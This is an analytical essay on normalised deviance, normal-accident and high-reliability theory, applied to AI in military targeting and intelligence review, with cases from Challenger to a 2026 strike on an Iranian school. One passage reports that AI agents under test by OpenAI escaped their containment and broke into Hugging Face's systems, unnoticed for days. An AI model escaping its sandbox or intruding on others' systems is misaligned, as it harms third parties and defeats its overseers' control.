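Two solid rocket boosters helped launch NASA's space shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. The designers didn't expect hot gas to reach the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away part of one.

In her study of the decisions that followed, Vaughan found a recurring sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger, and officials formally acknowledged that the risk had grown. The engineers then studied the damage and calculated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal. Officials accepted the risk in writing, and the shuttle flew. With each safe return, everyone came to expect that amount of damage, and only worse damage counted as a warning. In the summer of 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, but the responsible manager then waived it for every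 flight.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 12°C, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, in which people who urged caution had to prove the launch unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven astronauts.

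Nobody had noticed the warning in the data from the uneventful flights. The presidential commission on the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights and found heat damage to O-rings on each of the four with joints at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. The discussion on the night before the launch had centred on the flights with damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so the link with temperature was hard to see.

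Unlike in the other two cases, the people involved kept a written record, discussing the erosion in official reviews and signing the waivers that NASA's rules allowed. Vaughan therefore rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Her account explains the managers' confidence better than the engineers' concerns. Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol had warned his superiors in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew, so the damage had not become normal to him.

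### What an uneventful record can prove

In all three cases people took comfort from the fact that nothing had gone wrong so far. How much comfort that should give can be calculated. If each case has the same small chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For anything beyond a few dozen cases it is very close to

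*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred approvals without a known error therefore still allow an error rate of 1%. In a headquarters that approves 1,000 proposals a day, that would be 10 errors a day, and it would have collected its 300 clean approvals in just over seven hours. The true rate may be much lower than 1%. The record simply can't show that it is.

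The shuttle's 24 safe flights were consistent with a failure rate as high as about 12%, or one loss in every eight or nine launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, reported that NASA managers put the risk at around one in 100,000. Supporting that figure from experience alone would have taken about 300,000 safe launches. In Iraq, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that the operation had flown for over 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. By the same formula, that record was still consistent with one major accident every 333 days.

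The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. A new version of a model has no track record until somebody shows that it behaves like the old one. Uncommon cases have their own, much shorter record. If a command approves 30,000 proposals in a month and 30 of them involve buildings next to a hospital, the error rate for such buildings could still be about 10%, even if all 30,000 results were good.

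Most importantly, the formula holds only if someone would have noticed every failure. If only a share *d* of failures is noticed, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With *d* at one in ten, 300 approvals with no reported failure are consistent with an error rate as high as 10%, or 100 errors a day in the headquarters above. On a secret watchlist, where *d* may be close to zero, a lack of reported failures is almost no evidence that the error rate is low.

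Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. They suggest that repeated satisfactory use raises reliance faster than it should, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. They offer the idea as a sketch, without measurements, but it has some support because a reviewer grows more confident with each approval, even though only the approvals that somebody checks add evidence.

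Experience can still justify dropping a check. If outsiders who could reliably tell right decisions from wrong ones re-examined 30,000 approvals and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.01%, which would give a commander good reason to drop the check.

### When a waiver becomes the rule

Suppose a headquarters requires two officers to review every target that its software proposes, 200 a day. Fighting intensifies and proposals rise to 400 a day. The commander openly suspends the second review for two weeks so that the same officers can cover twice as many targets. Nobody reports a mistaken strike, so he renews the suspension twice. By autumn the software is back to 200 proposals a day, but the spare reviewers have moved to other jobs. At the next revision of the procedures, a staff officer deletes the second-review requirement so that the text matches what people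 do.

Nobody has broken a rule. The suspensions resemble NASA's waivers, since each was justified by the uneventful fortnight before it. Drift also sets in as new officers arrive. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025), an article from the US Army's safety centre, quotes an adviser who warns that a newcomer takes the shortcut for the way things have always been done, and that eventually "the correct rule is lost". If the paragraph had stayed in place and the remaining officer had ticked both boxes, the headquarters would have shown decoupling as well.

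The commander might still be right to drop the second review. Second reviews can be worthless, for example if the second officer always agrees with the first, and they can even make the first reviewer less careful. Many rules were also written for older equipment or a different war, and an organisation that never dropped one would soon be unable to work. Changing the text also ends the kind of false belief that misled the F-15 pilots, because a lawyer at another headquarters who reads the new procedure will at least know that only one officer has looked at each target.

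Whether the commander has learned anything from dropping the second review depends on what that review used to catch. Suppose it stopped one in every 200 targets that the first reviewer had passed. At 400 targets a day, that would come to 28 bad targets over the first fortnight. The commander heard of none. The first reviewers may have become more careful once nobody was checking behind them, or 28 mistaken strikes may have gone unnoticed, and the commander can't tell which from the lack of reports.

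He could find out by having an officer carry out the old second review on a random sample of approved targets. If nothing had changed, a sample of 600 would contain three errors on average, with only a 5% chance of containing none. At half an hour per target, the reviews would take 300 hours, which is a lot during a surge but not much over the following months. Finding no errors would be good evidence that the headquarters no longer needs the second review, while finding two or three would suggest that it does.

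In the story, nobody took a sample, so the change is deviance in Vaughan's sense even though every step was authorised. The headquarters dropped a check without looking for the errors it was meant to stop. The change would have been learning if the commander had ordered the sample and said beforehand what result would bring back the second review.

### The argument that AI developers are repeating the pattern

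Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Agencies and armed forces buy these models, so their own oversight depends partly on the suppliers' testing. The argument runs:

1. The same four conditions came before the Challenger accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They were pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.
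2. These conditions come from the way organisations work under competition, and don't depend on bad people or on a particular technology.
3. All four are present together in AI companies today.
4. AI makes the drift harder to see, because the field has no mature safety standard to measure against and the systems are opaque.
5. A company can therefore complete every safety process it has set itself and still drift towards a disaster.

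The obvious objection to the first premise is that Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had ended badly. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations with hazardous technology have all four conditions, and that nine of those 900 suffer a disaster. Anyone who studies three of the nine disasters will find all four conditions each time, and the conditions will look like the cause, even though about 90% of the organisations without a disaster also have them and only 1% of the organisations with all four suffer one. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit. They say that they picked the cases for their unusually full records, and that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

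The evidence cited for the second premise is a 2023 review of 33 studies, which found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The process is therefore probably common, and AI companies are probably not immune. But if it is common in organisations that never have a disaster, finding it in an AI company is weaker evidence of danger.

The third premise is best supported on oversight, since the companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. On secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. Those accounts deserve attention, but people who leave in protest aren't a representative sample of staff. The claim that each release without a catastrophe lowers the bar for the next is plausible and fits the arithmetic of clean records, but Barkett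 and colleagues don't document a particular decision in which this happened, whereas Vaughan did so for NASA, flight by flight.

The fourth premise partly undercuts the argument, because if a field has no settled standard, it is hard to say what its members are deviating from. A company that loosens a safety policy might be abandoning a sound rule or correcting a badly designed first guess. Barkett and colleagues answer that without a standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. That is a reason to worry, but it does not help distinguish these two cases.

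Hindsight makes normalisation harder to judge. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more predictable than did people who didn't know. A reader who knows that the O-rings failed sees a steady progression towards disaster, but a manager in 1985 saw one troublesome part among many. By 1986 NASA had accepted hundreds of other risks on paper, and most of them never hurt anyone. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence for normalisation appears only after a failure, and that what they see in AI companies is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

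The paper proposes a partial test of whether AI companies are learning or normalising deviance, which can be run without waiting for a disaster. Researchers would collect every revision of the companies' safety policies and see what each one followed. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and should grow more permissive after competitors' moves if they are normalising deviance. This is the most useful idea in the paper, but it would be hard to carry out. Companies revise these policies only occasionally and competitors release models constantly, so nearly every revision will come soon after a rival's release. The people who classify the changes as stricter or looser should also not know the dates, or hindsight will bias their judgements.

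Another objection to the argument is that AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did, and some of them publish research on it. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the structure stays the same, and NASA's history supports them. The agency knew the lessons of Challenger well, yet it came to treat foam strikes on the shuttle as routine, and one of them led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

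The companies have begun to publish accounts of their own failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report as proof that their concern is no longer hypothetical. By OpenAI's account, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible. Until then, anyone at OpenAI counting uneventful tests would probably have included this one.

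That delay shows that even a well-staffed developer can't assume it will notice its own failures. It doesn't show that OpenAI had normalised such failures, which would require evidence that staff had seen smaller escapes before and grown used to them. OpenAI was also reporting on itself, as the NSA's director was with the alert list, though publishing the report gives outsiders something to check.

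Barkett and colleagues admit that they treat companies and governments as versions of the same thing, and they suggest also applying the test to states. Defence ministries publish some of their testing and procurement rules, so researchers could follow the revisions. By this test, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which Hegseth justified by citing the race with rivals, looks more like a response to competition than to new safety information. One document can't establish a trend, but the White House has ordered annual reviews of the directive on autonomous weapons, which should give researchers a longer series to examine.

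## The dispute over whether disciplined organisations can prevent accidents

An agency could in principle correct every fault described so far by giving reviewers enough time, protecting those who refuse approval, re-examining a sample of approvals and keeping its rules in line with its practice. Sociologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether an organisation this disciplined would still have serious accidents.

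### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that with some technologies it would. He came to this view after studying the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a stuck valve and misleading readings led operators to shut off pumps that the reactor needed. The argument of Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), has five steps:

1. Some systems have interactive complexity, which means that their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't understand in time.
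2. Some systems have tight coupling, which means that there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one spreads to others before anyone can step in.
3. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because the people closest to an unfamiliar problem must be free to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling calls for centralised control, because one person's improvisation can upset distant parts of the system within seconds.
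4. No organisation can fully meet both demands at once.
5. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore sooner or later have an accident that no management could have prevented. Perrow called this a normal accident.

*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives an example of complexity. On 3 June 1980 a computer chip failed at the headquarters that watched for missile attacks on North America, and the computers there displayed a warning that the Soviet Union had just launched a massive nuclear strike. The operators took some time to establish that the warning was false and to trace the cause. On a car assembly line, by contrast, a jammed station stops the next one and everybody can see why.

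A post office is loosely coupled, because letters can wait overnight if a sorting machine breaks. A nuclear reactor is tightly coupled, because its fuel gives off heat even after shutdown and the cooling can't wait. Perrow's theory applies only to systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. That excludes dams, which can fail quickly but have simple workings, and universities, which are complex but where a problem in one department seldom spreads quickly to others. The voice-matching agency would be loosely coupled if an officer spent a day checking each match before anyone acted on it, and tightly coupled if a match at a border gate led to an arrest within seconds.

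A "normal" accident can be rare. If a system has a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Any constant risk adds up this way. Perrow's distinctive claim is that better management can't push the yearly risk close to zero, because each new safeguard adds parts that can interact with the rest. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, whose core partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow wanted designers to divide systems into modules so that a failure in one couldn't spread. Where that was impossible and an accident would be catastrophic, as with nuclear power, he wanted society to give up the technology.

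In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and two or more failures still combine to bring the system down. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, Fukushima and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which he blamed on management, so by his account many of the most famous industrial disasters were preventable. The definition also makes the theory hard to test, because inquiries nearly always find that somebody cut a corner.

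### What the Berkeley researchers observed

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that seemed likely to have disasters but hadn't. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They started with a one-day workshop aboard the USS Carl Vinson. After that they relied on intensive case studies, because a questionnaire is useful only to researchers who already know roughly how an organisation works.

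Their main finding, which bears on the fourth step of Perrow's argument, was that these organisations changed how they made decisions as circumstances changed. Rank determined who made decisions in routine work, but when the pace rose or something went wrong, whoever knew most about the problem made them. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. Managers monitored operational decisions and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Crews trained continuously, and sailors watched one another's work. A carrier had twenty kinds of communication device so that urgent information could travel by several routes.

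In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: people study every near miss and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder.
- Reluctance to simplify: they look for several explanations of an odd event and want colleagues with different training to challenge the obvious one.
- Sensitivity to operations: somebody always knows what the system is doing now and whether its behaviour fits what went into it.
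- Commitment to resilience: teams practise recovering from surprises as well as preventing them.
- Under-specification of structures: people make the decisions that fall within their own expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Later versions of the list have "deference to expertise" in this place, meaning that in a crisis the person who can solve the problem decides, whatever their rank.

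Roberts concedes that most of this research picked organisations that the researchers already thought were reliable, or ought to be. Without comparable unreliable ones, nobody can tell which habits made the difference, because sailors on a badly run carrier might also watch one another. The group also had not seen these organisations develop, so it could have mistaken an outdated habit for a safeguard. Roberts illustrates this with an old army story, probably untrue, about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist held out. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the position dated from when someone had to hold the horses.

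### Sagan's test on American nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two bodies of work in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using evidence from formerly classified archives. He drew up a list of what each would lead one to expect, which Borrie reproduces. These are four of its rows, in simplified form:

| | High-reliability research | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
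| Safety | It is the organisation's first goal | It competes with other goals |
| Backups | They make the whole more reliable than its parts | They add complexity and encourage people to take risks |
| Training | Constant drills and simulations keep operations reliable | Nobody can rehearse an event that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | People learn from accidents and simulations | Denial, faulty reports and rewritten history get in the way |

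Nuclear weapons looked like a hard test for Perrow's theory of normal accidents, because no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Signs of such accidents there would therefore support the theory more strongly than signs from an industry known for disasters.

One of the near-accidents Sagan described took place during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. A man drove onto the runway to stop them.

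Sagan devoted a chapter to a bomber that crashed near Thule air base in Greenland in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bomber was there to watch the base's missile-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent commanders could find out whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If the bomber had crashed into the base, commanders could have lost contact with both it and the radar, as they would in an attack, so the bomber could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

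Borrie reports that Sagan found all the characteristics of a "normal accident" organisation in the American nuclear command. In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of the work, Sagan gave three reasons. Backups in complex organisations often share hidden weaknesses, one failure quickly causes others when systems are tightly coupled, and people protect the interests of their own unit, which limits what they learn from accidents. As an example of this protectiveness, Borrie describes how the Air Force in the 1970s resisted extra safety devices that nuclear scientists wanted to install in warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

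Sagan's book concludes that the organisations did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected, a judgement quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He wanted people who claimed that nuclear weapons could stay safe indefinitely to prove it, rather than point to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

Near-accidents can't quite settle the dispute, because each side can cite them as evidence. In 1961 a bomber dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. By Borrie's account, a single low-voltage switch stopped one of them from detonating after all its other safety systems had failed. A follower of Perrow would point to the systems that failed, while a follower of the Berkeley group could answer that the designers had fitted enough of them for one to hold. Deciding between these readings would require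 knowing how often the last safeguard fails, and there are too few cases to tell. In a 1994 reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte protested that Sagan had overstated his group's position, saying they had never promised that good management could prevent every accident.

### Objections from Leveson and Hopkins

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), three engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that the Berkeley group's organisations were not the kind Perrow wrote about. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so a controller who makes a mistake usually has time to correct it. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte himself wrote that the people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their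 work, which rules out interactive complexity by definition. If so, Perrow's theory would have predicted their good records.

Safety was also easy to put first in these places, because a peacetime carrier's main task is to launch and land its aircraft safely. In war, safety has to compete with speed and the wider military plan. The sailor's power to abort a landing is also less impressive than it sounds, because a sailor can't order a landing, and an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the space shuttle, which at any time had over 3,000 waivers for a little more than 4,000 critical components.

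Their most useful point is that reliability and safety are different. On the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs and the software both worked as their designers intended, but the software treated a signal from the opening legs as proof of touchdown and shut off the engines too early. AI oversight can fail in the same way. The software might correctly match a voice to a telephone, and the analyst might correctly confirm the match, without either being required to check who was using the telephone that day.

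Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and they can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause, as lifeboats do on a ship. Perrow also recommended loosening coupling, so the remaining disagreement is about how many systems allow it at an acceptable cost.

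Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, complained that neither camp had defined its terms well enough. Roberts cites his point that there is no agreed definition of a high-reliability organisation, and answers with six criteria that Rochlin set out in 1993. One is that people notice and criticise any decline in service or safety almost immediately. But these criteria mostly describe demands on an organisation, and an airline with a poor record could meet them. Roberts had earlier proposed counting the times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but didn't, and calling it highly reliable if the count reached tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test. A headquarters that approved 100,000 strikes and hit the wrong building in 1,000 of them would pass, because it avoided disaster 99,000 times.

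Hopkins also argued that Three Mile Island wasn't a normal accident. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a similar stuck valve and had also cut back the emergency cooling, without serious harm. An engineer at the supplier of both reactors urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, the example on which Perrow founded his theory belongs with Turner's disasters, in which somebody already had the information that would have prevented the accident.

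### When a second reviewer helps

The two theories also give a headquarters opposite advice about whether to add a second reviewer. Suppose 1,000 wrong recommendations reach a reviewer who misses 10% of them, so that she lets 100 through. A second reviewer who also misses 10%, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, would let through only 10 of those 100. But if he sees her approval and relies on it, he might miss half of them, letting 50 through. That is still half as many errors as she would let through alone, but five times as many as a manager would expect from multiplying 10% by 10%.

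Sagan returned to this after the attacks of September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* he described three ways in which extra protection can backfire:

- Common-mode error, in which one cause defeats the main safeguard and its backup together. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off the oil plugs of each one.
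- Social shirking, in which people take less care because somebody else is also responsible.
- Overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes bigger risks.

All three can affect people who review AI output. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when she works alone, but 20% when she relaxes because a colleague checks after her. If the colleague misses half of the errors that reach him, 10% still get through, and the headquarters is paying two people for the same result. If her miss rate rises to 30%, 15% get through, which is more than if she worked alone. A commander who trusts the double check might also double the number of proposals.

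Common-mode errors, which affect every reviewer in the same way, limit how far adding reviewers can reduce the total. Suppose that in 5% of wrong recommendations, the evidence on the screen is misleading because the map is out of date. However many reviewers check the same map, at least 5% of the wrong recommendations will get through.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though a simulation can show only that an effect follows from its assumptions. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepted that the number of guards needs careful thought, but pointed out that Sagan hadn't shown that extra guards brought no benefit. The arithmetic supports Bunn, because a second reviewer helps whenever the product of the two reviewers'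 miss rates is lower than the first reviewer's miss rate when working alone. Even a colleague who misses half the errors helps, unless the first reviewer starts to miss at least twice as many as before.

### The case for high reliability in organisations that use AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich applied the Berkeley research to his own field. He argued that because every AI system works inside a human organisation, the people and the software must together achieve high reliability in high-risk uses. He wanted AI systems to monitor their own behaviour for anomalies and near misses, and to combine several different models so that a fault in one wouldn't decide the result.

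Dietterich also argued that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable. His example is face recognition. Across 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts were wrong. He didn't know the force's procedures, but thought it could manage this many errors if officers checked every alert and looked for patterns in the false ones. He contrasted this with a proposal to put face recognition in the body cameras of American police. An officer alone with someone she believes to be armed can't stop to check an alert, so the software would be dangerous there even if it is acceptable at public events.

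A manager can apply this test before buying anything. In a talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich gave a broader rule that AI should not be deployed unless "the human organization is highly reliable". This rule is harder to use because the Berkeley group recognised such organisations partly by their long records, which a new AI unit doesn't have.

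Dietterich's boldest proposal is that AI should monitor the people on its team and have the power to halt operations if it detects overconfidence, fatigue or complacency. The captain lacked that power, and her colonel reinstated the strikes she refused. The system would need to tell a complacent crew from a calm one, and its false alarms would stop legitimate work. In the talk, Dietterich graded the AI of the time on the skills that high reliability demands, giving autonomous systems an A for keeping track of a situation, a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. Today's models would surely improvise better, but the agents that improvised their way into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that skill at improvising isn't enough.

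### Faults that arrive with the software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks that both theories start too late. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he observes that researchers of either school study an armed force after it has received a system, when contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. American defence software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, the contractor designs and builds to them, and operators try the product near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design.

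His clearest example is the destruction of a barracks at Dhahran in the 1991 Gulf War. A Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost accuracy when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. The failure was foreseeable, but better discipline in the battery wouldn't have helped because its soldiers had never heard of the problem.

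Ding also offers a different explanation of why the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't show whether an altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with an earlier system in the Vietnam War. He had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his boss didn't listen. By one reconstruction, Aegis had also reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so crew members who asked about the old number got the wrong altitude. Perrow could call that an unforeseen interaction, but Ding argues that the designers should at least have made the system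 alert operators when it reassigned a number.

Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force planned its flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The software began to fail under the volume of flights, and the developers fixed it within 12 hours while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. He attributes the quick repair to years of frequent releases and constant contact with users.

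Three accidents and one success are weak evidence for a general theory. Ding studied waterfall systems that had failed, but not those that had worked for decades. He admits that the Kabul software succeeded in only one operation, where a mistake might have forced an aircraft to land in the wrong place but wouldn't have fired a missile. Even so, his account fits the voice-matching agency well. If its analysts had helped design the approval screen, someone would probably have asked for the age of the recording.

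The frequent software releases Ding recommends conflict with high reliability in one respect, because they give reviewers a new system to learn every few weeks, with no track record. The crews the Berkeley group studied had used much the same equipment for years. The Pentagon's plan to install models within 30 days of release has the speed Ding recommends, but his argument depends on operators shaping the design. He warns that the department has promoted faster software development mainly for efficiency, and that its practice lags behind its rhetoric.

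### Patriot and Aegis

Comparing two American air defence systems gives a rough test of whether organisation matters when the automation is similar. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both find, classify and engage targets with little human help.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By Ding's count, these were three of only 12 Patriot engagements in the war. The crews were fairly inexperienced and relied heavily on the system's output.

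After the Vincennes incident, the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers, according to Dietterich, who cites *Army of None* (2018) by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. Scharre describes Aegis crews who decide in advance how much the system may do on its own in each situation, rehearse those settings and treat the automation as a tool for carrying out the captain's intentions. Patriot crews, in his account, had learned to trust the machine. Scharre took this as evidence that an organisation can run such a weapon more safely, though not perfectly.

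The Patriot and Aegis records are hard to compare because the Patriot crews faced a real war in crowded skies, while Aegis crews rarely fired at aircraft in the years after 1988. If Aegis crews had made mistakes as often as Patriot crews, in a quarter of their engagements, they would still have had a 24% chance of getting through five without one. The chance of a mistake-free record would fall below 5% only after 11 engagements.

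The technology also differed. Patriot had a known fault in identifying friendly aircraft, which had appeared in training exercises and had never been properly fixed. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and such poor information, although a Pentagon panel recommended giving operators more control.

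The Navy has also had serious accidents. In 2017 two Aegis destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships within about two months, killing 17 sailors. The McCain's watch was badly tired and hadn't had enough training on a new touch-screen steering system. High reliability in one part of a ship evidently doesn't spread to the rest, which matches Roberts's caution that her group had studied only subunits. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived.

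Judging by the two systems, crews who understand their system's settings and expect it to be wrong probably make fewer mistakes than crews who trust it. Nobody has measured how many fewer, and good crews can't fully make up for a bad identification system.

### Which conditions of high reliability an agency using AI meets

High-reliability practices such as checklists work less well when people don't understand the technology. A pilot's checklist works because engineers know which few steps will cause a crash if missed. Nobody has an equivalent list for a language model, because even its developers can't fully explain why it gets one question right and a similar one wrong.

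Checklists can disappoint even in medicine, a fairly well understood field. A 2009 study found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world tried a surgical checklist. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, found no significant drop in deaths after the province told its hospitals to use one. One possible reason is that staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. Staff at an intelligence agency that borrowed a checklist for its AI could easily do the same.

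Other practices transfer more easily because they don't require knowing how the model works. An analyst can report a near miss, or stop the queue when the outputs look odd, without understanding the cause. How well these practices work depends on the conditions around them.

| Condition | At the sites the Berkeley group studied | At an agency using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Equipment and procedures changed slowly over decades | Mostly lacking, since a supplier may replace the model within weeks |
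| Quick feedback | A bad landing is obvious within seconds | Lacking for watchlists and many strikes, present where a person soon checks the result, as in translation |
| Generous resources | Constant training, spare staff and permission to slow down | Often money for software, but few people to check it |
| Public intolerance of failure | A crash or a radiation leak brings immediate outrage | Partial, and stronger for some errors than for others |

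An agency can improve stability and resources. It can keep one version of a model for a year and learn its faults, but it would then be using an older model than its rivals. It can also hire reviewers, though the Pentagon has struggled to fill even its responsible AI division. Slow feedback is harder to change because it comes partly from secrecy and partly from war.

Public intolerance of failure can even make oversight harder at an intelligence agency. When an airliner crashes, the public blames the airline and its regulator, so both have reason to prevent the next crash. After the attacks of September 2001, the American public and Congress blamed the intelligence agencies for failing to put certain people on a watchlist, but few voters ever hear about someone who was put on one by mistake. An agency in that position has good reason to set its software to flag more people, which gives its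 reviewers more false matches to catch.

Shipboard air defence comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The equipment is older and better tested than most AI, the Navy spends heavily on training, and the crew usually finds out quickly what its missile hit. The sailors may also die if they make a mistake. But they have only minutes or seconds to check anything. The headquarters that plans strikes on buildings has days, but it meets almost none of the conditions.

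## The 2026 strike on the Minab school as a test of these explanations

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Bloomberg put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and no other American targeting error this century had killed more children.

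Other counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and the Bulgarian news story *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* attributes the same figures to the local prosecutor. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. In every count that separates children from adults, a large majority of the dead were children.

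### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to choose targets. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

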